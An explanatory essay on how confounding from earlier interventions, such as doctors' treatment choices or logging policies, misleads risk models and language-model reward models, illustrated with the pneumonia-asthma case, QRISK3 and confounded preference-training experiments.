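# Learning values from outcomes already shaped by past human interventions

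## What does it mean for an outcome to be shaped by an earlier intervention?

Many AI systems learn from records of outcomes, such as whether a patient died, whether a car crashed, or which of two answers somebody liked better. They have to infer from these records how good or bad things are, and they usually treat the recorded outcome as a fact about the case alone. Often, though, someone had already acted on the case, and the outcome is partly a result of that action. Epidemiologists have long worked on this problem because they mostly have to rely on data from ordinary life and care, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

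An *intervention* is any action a person or system took in a case before its outcome was recorded. Medical writers call it a *treatment*. AI training data contain the results of several kinds. Doctors treat the patients whose outcomes later train a risk model. Moderators take down posts before most readers see them. Safety drivers take the wheel of a self-driving car before it reaches an obstacle, editors fix a model's draft before anyone rates it, and ranking systems display only some items, so the rest collect no clicks or ratings.

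### One record and what it leaves out

A logged record contains the case as it stood beforehand (X), the intervention (A) and the outcome (Y). In the epidemiological methods textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) start with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart on January 1 and dies five days later. They ask the reader to imagine knowing, by divine revelation, that he would still have been alive that day without the transplant. Hera also receives a heart on January 1 and survives, but she would have survived without it.

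The *potential outcome* Y(a) is the outcome a case would have had under intervention a, whether or not anyone carried it out. Here a = 1 means a transplant, a = 0 means no transplant, and Y = 1 means death. Zeus has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, so the transplant killed him. Hera has Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 0, so it made no difference to whether she died. Both had transplants, so the hospital can observe only Y(1) for each of them. Although both files are complete and correct, nobody could tell from either one whether the transplant mattered.

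The same triple applies when the action is a piece of text. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which X is a post by someone seeking mental health support together with the conversation so far, A is the reply, and Y measures the reply's empathy or how well the conversation went. Zeus had two potential outcomes, whereas this person has one for every possible reply, and the log records only one of them.

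### Where the interventions came from

Which potential outcome gets recorded depends on the *logging policy*, the rule or habit by which people or systems chose interventions while the data were being collected. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), a paper on learning from the logs of interactive systems, uses the term for the algorithm that was running at the time. It describes such logs as both biased and incomplete, because they over-represent the choices the algorithm favoured and lack feedback on the alternatives. A hospital ward also has a logging policy, though probably nobody wrote it down. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010), which tested its methods on online advertising, identifies the main difficulty in many settings as having the data without knowing the policy behind them.

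A case's *propensity* is the probability, given what the record contains, that it would receive the intervention it did receive. In symbols it is P(A = a | X). Hernán and Robins place Zeus in an extended family of twenty, all waiting for hearts. Eight are in non-critical condition and have a 50% chance of a transplant. Twelve are in critical condition and have a 75% chance. The deaths come out like this:

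| Condition | Deaths with transplant | Deaths without transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Non-critical | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Critical | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Everyone | 7 of 13 (54%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

Within each condition, transplants make no difference to the death rate. They look harmful in the bottom row because nine of the thirteen transplant patients were critical, compared with three of the seven others. Critical condition is a *confounder* here because it influences both which intervention a patient gets and what happens to the patient. If it is the only confounder, ten of the twenty patients would have died whether everyone or nobody had received a heart.

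When confounding arises because treatment goes to those who seem to need it, as in this family, epidemiologists speak of *confounding by indication*.

Didelez, in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, defines confounding as the presence of common causes of treatment and outcome, but deliberately does not define a confounder, because whether a variable needs adjusting for depends on what else is in the analysis. Suppose a disease prompts a transplant and raises the risk of death only by damaging the kidneys. An analyst who adjusts for kidney damage can then leave the disease out. For most purposes, a looser definition of "confounder" is enough.

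### Two kinds of prediction

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict Y from X and ignores A. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the model's output risk *under current care*, meaning the chance of the outcome if doctors go on treating such patients as they did in the data. In symbols, this is E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with the same X. A *prediction under interventions*, written E[Y(a) | X], estimates the outcome if someone gave, or withheld, a named intervention.

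Risk under current care is a mixture:

E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(A = a | X) · E[Y | A = a, X]

Because the weights are the propensities, the figure depends on the logging policy. It can go out of date when the policy changes, even if the patients and the drugs stay the same.

British doctors use QRISK3 when deciding whether to start a patient on statins. It estimates the patient's ten-year risk under current care, because its developers did not account for people in the data who began taking statins during follow-up. A prediction under interventions would instead estimate her ten-year risk if she never took a statin.

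Risk under current care may be enough for planning hospital beds, provided that care stays the same. It is the wrong number for deciding on the treatment itself, since a patient's risk may be low precisely because similar patients were treated. One well-known pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk for this reason. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) criticizes the QRISK family on the same grounds, arguing that it lacks the causal machinery such decisions need. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that doctor and patient should ideally see both the risk with treatment and the risk without it. Sometimes one is enough, since a low untreated risk may make it unnecessary to ask how well the drug works.

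A model that includes treatment as an input may still not predict what would happen if a patient's treatment changed. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%. This doesn't mean that she should stop taking her medication. A likelier explanation is that people on the medication more often had an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, which is not among the model's inputs. The 11% describes people who were not taking such medication when follow-up started, and they were probably healthier to begin with.

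### When the log is enough

Three assumptions together allow an analyst to use E[Y | A = a, X], which the log contains, to infer the missing E[Y(a) | X].

*Consistency* is the assumption that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the intervention the case received: if A = a, then Y = Y(a). It fails whenever the label a covers several different interventions. Hernán and Robins imagine Zeus gaining 20 kilograms by exercising less and dying of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same 20 kilograms by eating more and has no heart attack, so "gaining 20 kilograms" does not define a single potential outcome. The notation also assumes that Zeus's outcome does not depend on the treatment Hera receives, which may not hold for infections or anything else that spreads between people.

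*Exchangeability*, or unconfoundedness, is the assumption that, given what the record contains, knowing which intervention was chosen does not help predict the potential outcomes. In symbols, Y(a) ⊥ A | X, where ⊥ means "is independent of". In the family of twenty, it holds if doctors considered the patient's condition and nothing else related to survival. It fails if they also preferred to give hearts to non-smokers and nobody recorded who smoked. The data cannot be used to test whether the assumption holds, because a test would require knowing Y(a) for people who did not receive a.

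*Positivity*, or overlap, is the assumption that every kind of case had some chance of receiving every intervention of interest: P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs in the population. If surgeons transplanted a heart into every critical patient, the log would contain no untreated critical patients, so there would be no cases from which to compute their average outcome. Analysts can sometimes check positivity by inspecting the data, which they cannot do for exchangeability.

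With the three in place, the step from log to potential outcome takes two lines:

E[Y(a) | X] = E[Y(a) | A = a, X]  (exchangeability)

= E[Y | A = a, X]  (consistency)

Positivity guarantees that the right-hand sides exist. A quantity is *identifiable* when the assumptions and data together determine a single value for it, as they do here. Without exchangeability, it would not be identifiable. The same twenty records would fit a transplant that saves lives, if unrecorded dangers such as smoking were more common among those who got hearts, or one that kills, if those dangers were more common among the rest. More records of the same kind would not show which is true.

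In an ideal randomised experiment, the assumptions hold by design because a coin toss or a computer determines the intervention. In other studies, they are claims about how the data were generated, and Hernán and Robins describe them as "often heroic".

### Two senses of learning values

"Learning values" can mean estimating how good the outcome of an action is. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, a *value function* estimates the total future reward from a given situation. A doctor who wants to know a patient's chances on a drug needs a similar estimate. What counts as good, such as survival or a test that passes, is decided in advance, and only what leads to it is uncertain.

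The phrase can also mean estimating what people care about. Developers usually do this with a *reward model*, which is trained on ratings, choices or outcomes to score an AI system's output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard procedure. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In one of the survey's examples, a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer.

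Nobody observes the score itself. To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point wins about 73% of comparisons and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts r until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. Only differences matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward model fitted this way can rank two answers to a question without implying that either is any good.

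*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the prompt and a pair of answers as the intervention and the person's choice between the answers as the outcome. Each person has a potential choice for every pair of answers to every prompt, but the data record only a few of these. If consistency, exchangeability and positivity hold, the share of people who preferred y to y′ among those who saw that pair equals the share of the whole population who would prefer y if shown it. Otherwise, a reward model may fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about what the population prefers.

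Earlier interventions mislead the two kinds of learner differently. A learner that estimates outcomes credits or blames the case, or the system under study, for effects that something else caused. If a safety driver brakes in time, for example, the log shows a journey without a crash. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives an example from coding. The difficulty of a software project may influence both which AI assistant a programmer chooses and whether the resulting fix works, so an assistant that people save for hard problems will look worse than it is.

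A learner's estimates of people's preferences can be distorted by who rates what. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and rates its summaries highly. The ratings are sincere, but they come from people who chose the model to suit their taste, and readers who like detail might rate the same summaries lower. Randomly assigning a model to each reader would remove that distortion.

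An earlier system may have changed what people prefer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems trained and deployed with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. If years of short summaries have taught a reader to dislike long ones, her ratings accurately reflect what she now prefers. Collecting more ratings cannot settle whether a reward model should learn that preference or the one she would have had otherwise.

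## Why does a model trained on treated cases learn that dangerous cases are safe?

Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients with the same infection, half of them high-risk and half ordinary. The doctors give an intensive treatment to all of the high-risk patients and none of the ordinary ones.

| Group | Treated | Deaths in the records | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1,000 of 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 300 (30%) |
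| Ordinary | 0 of 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

A developer trains a model on these records to predict each patient's risk of death, using what the doctors knew when the patient arrived. It predicts a 6% risk for the high-risk patients and 10% for the ordinary patients. Both figures are correct under current care. But if the hospital wants to save beds and sends the high-risk patients home untreated because their predicted risk is lower, 300 of the next 1,000 will die instead of 60.

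The ranking comes out backwards because the treatment works well and the doctors give it reliably. It prevents 80% of the deaths in this group. If the doctors had treated only a share s of the high-risk patients, picked at random, the records would show a death rate of

0.30 × (1 − 0.8s)

which falls below the ordinary patients' 10% once s exceeds five in six. The better a hospital is at finding and treating the people in danger, the safer those people look in its data.

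### More records and higher accuracy

A million records from the same hospital would give the same 6% and 10%, only more precisely. None would describe a high-risk patient who went untreated, so positivity would still fail and the 30% would still be missing.

Testing the model on new patients doesn't reveal the problem either, because the same doctors treated them too. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of death and what happened, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. For the high-risk group, predicting 6% gives an error of about 0.056, while predicting 30%, the figure the hospital needs for its decision, gives an error of about 0.114.

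Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. In this example, the backwards ranking has an AUC of 0.57. Ranking the patients by their untreated risk gives 0.43, which is below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. A developer who keeps whichever model tests better will therefore keep the one that sends home the patients most at risk without treatment.

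### The pneumonia project

Something like this nearly happened in the 1990s, when an American project called Cost-Effective HealthCare tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30% of patients the models rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The team also varied the amount of training data for the neural network and found that using more than about 3,000 cases was unlikely to help much.

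Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the same patients to train a program that learns if-then rules. Raising the penalty for labelling a patient who died as low-risk made the program more cautious. With that penalty at 30 times the penalty for the opposite mistake, the program labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died, which is about the 1% death rate the project's doctors had said a usable model would need.

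However, all 15 died in hospital, as did everyone else in the data who died, because the database contained only inpatients. Both teams acknowledged this. Cooper and colleagues (1997) said they had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption is most likely to fail for the patients whom hospital care helps most. The team considered it unethical to randomise patients between home and hospital, because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested randomising doctors instead, so that only some had the model's advice, and comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

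*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule learner trained on one pneumonia dataset found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent these patients directly to intensive care, which was so effective that their death rate fell below average. A model trained on those records learns that asthma lowers risk, although people with asthma are in much greater danger if they aren't hospitalized.

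In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a real pattern in the data. They added that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and so probably get to a doctor sooner.

### Why the team set the neural networks aside

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a single weight. On the 14,199 inpatients, the difference was only about 0.02. The team still decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients.

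The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, but that alone would not have ruled them out, because the team knew of several possible repairs. It could retrain the networks without the asthma patients, remove the asthma field, or relabel the asthma patients as deaths to reflect the care they had needed, although relabeling would confuse care with death. The team worried that there might be similar patterns nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, in which case a network could learn that pregnancy is protective and recommend keeping them at home.

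Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk. But in that model the error was a single negative weight, which anyone could find and change to zero or a positive number. The team went ahead with models of this kind.

### Repairing a model by hand

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a *generalised additive model*. It computes the log-odds of death, ln(p / (1 − p)), as a sum:

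log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a baseline and each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age. A doctor can look at each curve on its own. The last sum covers ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. At least on this dataset, the readable model was no less accurate than the alternatives.

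Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The authors suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but leave this for further investigation. Caruana later added heart disease to the list.

Another curve showed a lower predicted risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test related to kidney function. This is probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who look well.

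An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Adding one point to a patient's score raises a 10% risk to about 23%. The model adds its terms together, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall.

Caruana says that deleting the asthma field before training does not solve the problem. Other features can carry the same information. One of the 46 in the pneumonia data was a count of each patient's diseases, which included asthma. Deletion also does not recover the missing risk. In the hospital example, a model that cannot tell the two groups apart predicts a risk of 8% for everyone, far below the 30% that high-risk patients face at home. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends leaving suspicious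 features in, seeing what the model learns from them and then editing the model.

Correcting the asthma term by hand is only a partial fix, because the expert needs a source for the new value. Setting the term to zero gives asthma patients roughly the same predicted risk as similar inpatients without asthma. If their risk at home is higher than that, the expert has to know how much higher, and the hospital records don't contain that information.

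Experts are also likely to correct only the errors that surprise them. If the doctors in the hospital example had treated a random half of the high-risk patients, the records would show an 18% death rate for that group, well above the 10% for ordinary patients. The curve would point in the expected direction, so probably nobody would correct it. But the 18% would still be 12 percentage points too low for deciding whom to leave untreated.

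Even a readable curve may be hard to interpret. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat the very old differently, but the jump could also be an artefact of the model. They warn against reading the curves causally, since some would change if a developer added or removed other features.

### Was it really intensive care?

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but later studies suggest it is incomplete. Zein and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, compared about 23,000 American inpatients with asthma to about 204,000 without it. All had pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a skin infection. After adjusting for factors including age, income and other illnesses, they found that the patients with asthma had 0.41 times the odds of dying in hospital. But these patients also had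 0.80 times the odds of entering intensive care, whereas the intensive-care explanation would predict more admissions. Zein and Erzurum propose that the overactive immune responses in asthma may help clear infections.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, found a similar gap among patients who were all already in intensive care. Within 28 days, 22% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34% of those without asthma. However, *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* found similar mortality in pneumonia patients with and without asthma, although those with asthma were younger.

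Selection could account for some of this. If doctors admit people with asthma at an earlier stage of illness as a precaution, inpatients with asthma will be less ill on average than other inpatients. The shorter stays and lower costs that Zein and Erzurum also found would fit this explanation, but they would also fit a protective immune response.

The objection to using the pneumonia model for admission decisions holds whether patients with asthma survived because of intensive care, early arrival or their own immune systems. Records of inpatients cannot show how these patients would have fared at home.

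The researchers later obtained data that included people treated outside hospital. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients from five institutions, and a neural network again predicted best. The researchers also changed the outcome to a "dire outcome", which could be death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Patients therefore no longer counted as safe cases if intensive care had rescued them from one of these emergencies. But doctors had still chosen who went home, presumably the healthier patients, so a simple comparison of home and hospital would be confounded by indication.

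### What to do with the treatment column

Confounding by indication can mislead a model in opposite directions. If the model ignores treatment, the people who usually get treated appear to be at low risk because the treatment helped them. If it includes treatment, the drug can appear harmful because the people who received it were already in more danger. Van Geloven and colleagues examine both approaches, and a third in which developers use data from only treated or only untreated patients.

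PREDICT includes blood pressure medication as a predictor. It gives the 75-year-old smoker a risk of 15% with the medication and 11% without, and a made-up population shows how an effective drug could still produce these figures. Suppose everyone on the medication has diagnosed hypertension, and the drug reduces their risk from 20% to 15%. Everyone else has no hypertension and a risk of 11%. A model that lacks the diagnosis will output exactly 15% and 11%, but if the woman stops taking her tablets, her risk will rise to 20%.

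Adding the diagnosis to the model's inputs would help if some people with hypertension went without medication. In the made-up population they all take it, so the model still couldn't learn the 20% figure.

Adding predictors can also do harm if some of them are consequences of the treatment. A British model of COVID-19 deaths made smoking look protective, probably in part because it adjusted for respiratory diseases that smoking causes. Van Geloven and colleagues report that France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies as a result.

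A developer who wants to know the risk with a treatment might train only on people who received it. One example is ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A systematic review found 58 observational studies behind prognostic models for ECMO patients. All 58 included only people who had received ECMO, but 11 stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it in new patients.

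Such a model describes the kind of patient doctors used to select for ECMO. Patients they would have turned down may differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture. The data also include nobody who went without ECMO, so even a perfect estimate of a patient's risk with ECMO wouldn't show whether that patient would do better without it.

Training only on untreated people has a related problem. For the woman in the PREDICT example, the model would again give about 11%, because the people not taking medication are the same relatively healthy people as before.

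Some developers go further and drop anyone who starts the medication during follow-up. But a person has to live long enough to start it, so people who die early stay in the data while many who live longer are removed. This makes the untreated risk look too high, a distortion epidemiologists call *immortal time bias*. Restriction can work with data from before the treatment existed, because nobody was selecting patients for it then.

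The pneumonia models combined restriction with the third approach. Their developers used only data from admitted patients and ignored how intensively the hospital had treated each one.

**Ignoring treatment.** QRISK3 ignores the statins that people start during follow-up, so a low figure from it is no reason to withhold them.

High risk estimates are also hard to use. If a patient's risk is high under current care, a doctor may want to treat more aggressively, but the model doesn't estimate what that would achieve. It is often unclear what "current care" included. A risk of 20% could describe people who had received every available drug or people who had received none, and these call for different decisions.

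According to van Geloven and colleagues, flexible machine-learning methods and large datasets do not solve these problems, because they lie in the structure of the data. They ask developers to state which treatment decision a model should inform, how doctors assigned that treatment in the data, and under which treatment each prediction holds. They also recommend choosing the model's inputs separately from the variables needed to correct for confounding. For instance, a developer could use the hypertension diagnosis to correct for who received medication without requiring doctors to enter it when using the model.

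### When risk under current care is the right answer

The pneumonia model is arguably accurate, because inpatients with asthma really did die less often. Caruana agrees that the pattern is not wrong in itself. An insurer setting prices or reserves needs to know how many patients will die given the care they will actually get. For that purpose the model should include the asthma effect, and removing it would make the forecasts worse.

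Reinforcement learning has a separate quantity for each of the two uses. The value function, V(x), is the average reward from situation x if the current policy keeps choosing the actions. The value of an action, Q(x, a), is the average reward if someone takes action a in situation x and the policy chooses any later actions. If survival counts as a reward of 1, the records in the hospital example give V = 0.94 for high-risk patients and V = 0.90 for ordinary ones, and an insurer can use these figures directly. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs Q(x, home), which is 0.70 for high-risk patients and 0.90 for ordinary ones.

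The insurer's defence therefore depends on the insurer not changing patients' care. If it stops paying for asthma patients' intensive care because they rarely die, it has based a treatment decision on a figure that is valid only if that care continues. If doctors start sending asthma patients to ordinary wards for reasons unrelated to the model, the forecast will be too low even for an insurer that only uses it to predict. The model's own predictions can also make it out of date by leading doctors to change treatment, which van Geloven and colleagues call the prediction paradox.

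## How does the same error enter the training of language models?

A hospital's risk model produces a number, and a person decides what to do with it. In language model training, developers adjust the language model to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly. If a word or habit merely accompanied good outcomes in the log, the language model will learn to use it more.

The outcomes might be votes on a forum answer, clicks on a headline, bookings of a holiday home, or prescription refills after a reminder. A *pointwise* reward model predicts the outcome of a single text, such as its click rate. A *pairwise* reward model learns from pairs of texts labelled by which did better, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. A common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes the text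 that did better in each pair more probable relative to the other.

A log rarely contains the side-by-side comparisons that paid annotators make. Different texts went to different people, often at different times and attached to different products.

### The "affordable" listing

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, imagines a language model that writes titles for Airbnb listings and learns from past reservations. Titles containing "affordable" did better, but hosts use the word for cheap places, and cheap places get more bookings anyway. Here are some made-up numbers for 2,000 listings:

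| Listings | Bookings with "affordable" | Bookings without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Luxury | 10 of 50 (20%) | 190 of 950 (20%) |
| All | 410 of 850 (48%) | 290 of 1,150 (25%) |

The word "affordable" makes no difference to bookings at either price. A reward model whose only input is the title will still learn that the word nearly doubles the chance of a booking, and the language model will start putting it everywhere. In Loghmani's example, someone asks for a title for a luxury riverside property and gets one that begins "Affordable log chalet".

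Price is the confounder, and in this table a developer could control for it by giving the reward model the price as well as the title. The log contains all four combinations, so the model could learn that only the price matters. One of Loghmani's simulations shows that this can fail.

### Three routes into the log

The same error can arise when people choose or edit the text. The host picked "affordable" because of the price. Users can also choose which language model writes for them, as in the examples from Jin and Syrgkanis, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that user-specific factors can confound preference data too. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can publish, rewrite or ignore. If clicks on a rewritten ad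 were logged under the original suggestion, the language model would be rewarded for the advertiser's work.

People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of click rates falling by more than half between the first and fifth positions, even for equally relevant items. A language model trained on such a log learns the effects of the earlier system's ranking as though they were users' tastes. Positivity fails for items that the system never showed. Even among the answers people do see, some are more likely than others to draw any feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this bias, which developers can try to correct by weighting.

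The error can enter through what someone did afterwards, which is the route that most resembles the pneumonia case. Suppose a clinic sends some patients a clear reminder to refill a prescription and others a vague one. Without any follow-up, 80% of patients would refill after the clear reminder and 50% after the vague one. But a nurse phones everyone who hasn't responded and persuades 90% of them, so the logged refill rates are 98% and 95%. A reward model trained on this log will score the two messages almost equally, because the nurse's calls closed most of the gap between them. If the clinic then relies on the language model's messages and stops the calls, the refill rates for the two messages will differ by 30 percentage points.

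Randomly assigning texts to listings and audiences would solve the first two problems, but randomising the reminders would not solve the third. It would correctly show that the wording matters little while the nurse is phoning, but the clinic would still need to know what happens when she doesn't phone.

### A planted greeting

Loghmani tested whether a preference learner picks up a harmless phrase that accompanies good scores. He used questions and answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a forum about university life where readers vote on answers. Earlier researchers had begun preference training with such votes and then used human feedback, but Loghmani left out the second stage.

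Answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people were on the site early in the week to vote on them. Questions showed the same weekly pattern, and so did the number of views per question, which makes better writing a less likely explanation.

Loghmani then added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday, so that the effect of the posting day would be easy to see in the model's output. He trained a small language model in two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learned to imitate the answers. In the DPO stage, it learned from pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring one labelled as better. He then had each version answer 3,000 new questions several times.

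| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Imitation alone would produce a figure of about 13.7%, since roughly one answer in seven came from a Monday. The preference stage raised it to 21.2%, although a greeting does not improve advice about academic life.

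The signal in the pairs was weak. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 52%. If Monday answers had no advantage and the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. Loghmani reports no comparison run with the greeting attached to randomly chosen answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the Monday advantage rather than some other effect of DPO. The experiment does show that preference training can amplify a useless marker well beyond its frequency in the data. Real logs would contain subtler markers that nobody would know to count.

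### Headlines with and without experiments

In a second study, Loghmani examines how much a developer loses by having only a log. The news site Upworthy used to run randomised tests that gave different readers different headlines for the same story. The tests show which headline really attracted more clicks, so they can be used to check conclusions drawn from a log alone.

For the experimental version, Loghmani trained models on pairs of headlines from the same test. For the observational version, he kept only one randomly chosen headline from each test, along with its click rate. He evaluated both on pairs from tests that neither had seen. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.82 when trained on experimental data and 0.74 when trained on observational data (0.5 is chance). Larger models did better with both kinds of data, but the gap between experimental and observational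 training stayed about the same.

A log is therefore still quite useful, at least for headlines. The 0.08 gap also doesn't measure confounding alone, because the observational version had only about 26% as many headlines to learn from and trained on click rates instead of direct comparisons. The test favored the log in one respect, because Loghmani chose at random which headline to keep, whereas an editor would have chosen it for a reason.

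The study's finding on *regularisation* is more worrying for a developer who has no experiments. Regularisation penalises large weights to discourage a model from fitting every pattern in its training data, and a number called λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-back data. For the largest model, that procedure picked λ = 18,000, but λ = 50,000 was best for ranking headlines in the randomised tests.

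The held-back data came from the same log as the training data. Upworthy's average click rate varied from month to month, and the monthly averages in the two sets had a correlation of at least 0.96. The reward model's input included the posting date, so learning which months had high click rates improved its predictions. But two headlines in the same randomised test ran at the same time, so knowing the month doesn't help to choose between them. Stronger regularisation suppressed the monthly pattern and improved the ranking. Larger models generally needed stronger regularisation, and a developer with only the log could not have found the right amount by the usual method.

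### When the developer knows the confounder

In real data, Loghmani could not tell how much of a date's effect was confounding. Upworthy's click rates might have risen in some months because new editors wrote better headlines, which would be a real effect of the text. He therefore simulated outcomes so that he could set the true effect.

He took sports articles from a news dataset and gave each headline an invented performance score. The aim was to train a language model to write headlines with positive sentiment, which stood in for quality. In the harder of two scenarios, which he calls *entangled*, the formulas were:

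performance = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

popularity = team score − 10.5 × sentiment + noise

The team score is 1 for a headline that mentions a West Coast team, 2 for a Central team and 3 for an East Coast team. The minus sign represents the idea that sad events draw bigger audiences. Putting the second formula into the first gives:

performance = −0.05 × sentiment + 0.1 × team score + noise

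Sentiment has a strong positive effect, but popularity masks it, so happier headlines do very slightly worse in the log. Loghmani trained reward models on these scores in several ways, used each to train a language model, and had each language model write 3,000 headlines.

| What the reward model learned from | Average sentiment | Headlines naming East Coast teams |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (supervised fine-tuning only) | 0.476 | 613 |
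| Observed performance | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| The same, with popularity added to the text input | 0.494 | 845 |
| The same, with popularity added as a number in the final layer | 0.521 | 808 |
| Performance with popularity's effect removed | 0.850 | 490 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 466 |

Training on observed performance taught the language model to mention popular teams but barely improved sentiment. Giving the reward model the popularity figure reduced mentions of East Coast teams, but mentions of West Coast and Central teams rose by about as much, and sentiment again barely improved.

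The effects of sentiment and popularity are hard to separate because they almost cancel. If two headlines about the same team have sentiments of 0.2 and 0.8, the happier one gains 0.60 from its sentiment and loses 0.63 through lower popularity, so its expected performance is only 0.03 lower. That difference is smaller than the typical random noise in the scores. A reward model that has learned neither effect will therefore predict nearly as well as one that has learned both, and training for accurate prediction does little to favour the second. With enough data and a close enough fit, a model given both the headline and its popularity could in principle separate the effects, since popularity is the only confounder and the first formula is a simple sum. But Loghmani's reward models made a single pass through 10,000 articles, which was probably too little.

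In his other scenario, popularity did not depend on sentiment, and supplying popularity as an input worked much better. Average sentiment was 0.727 without this input and 0.802 or 0.822 with it, depending on where it entered the model.

Loghmani's own method, *DeconfoundLM*, first estimates how much popularity adds to performance. For this he uses an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that shifts popularity but has no other connection to performance. He then subtracts popularity's estimated contribution from every score before training the reward model. If the estimate is right, what remains is

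performance − 0.1 × popularity = sentiment + noise

Now the reward model can predict the scores well only by learning about sentiment. The resulting headlines averaged 0.850, close to the 0.881 from a reward model that had the true sentiment with noise added.

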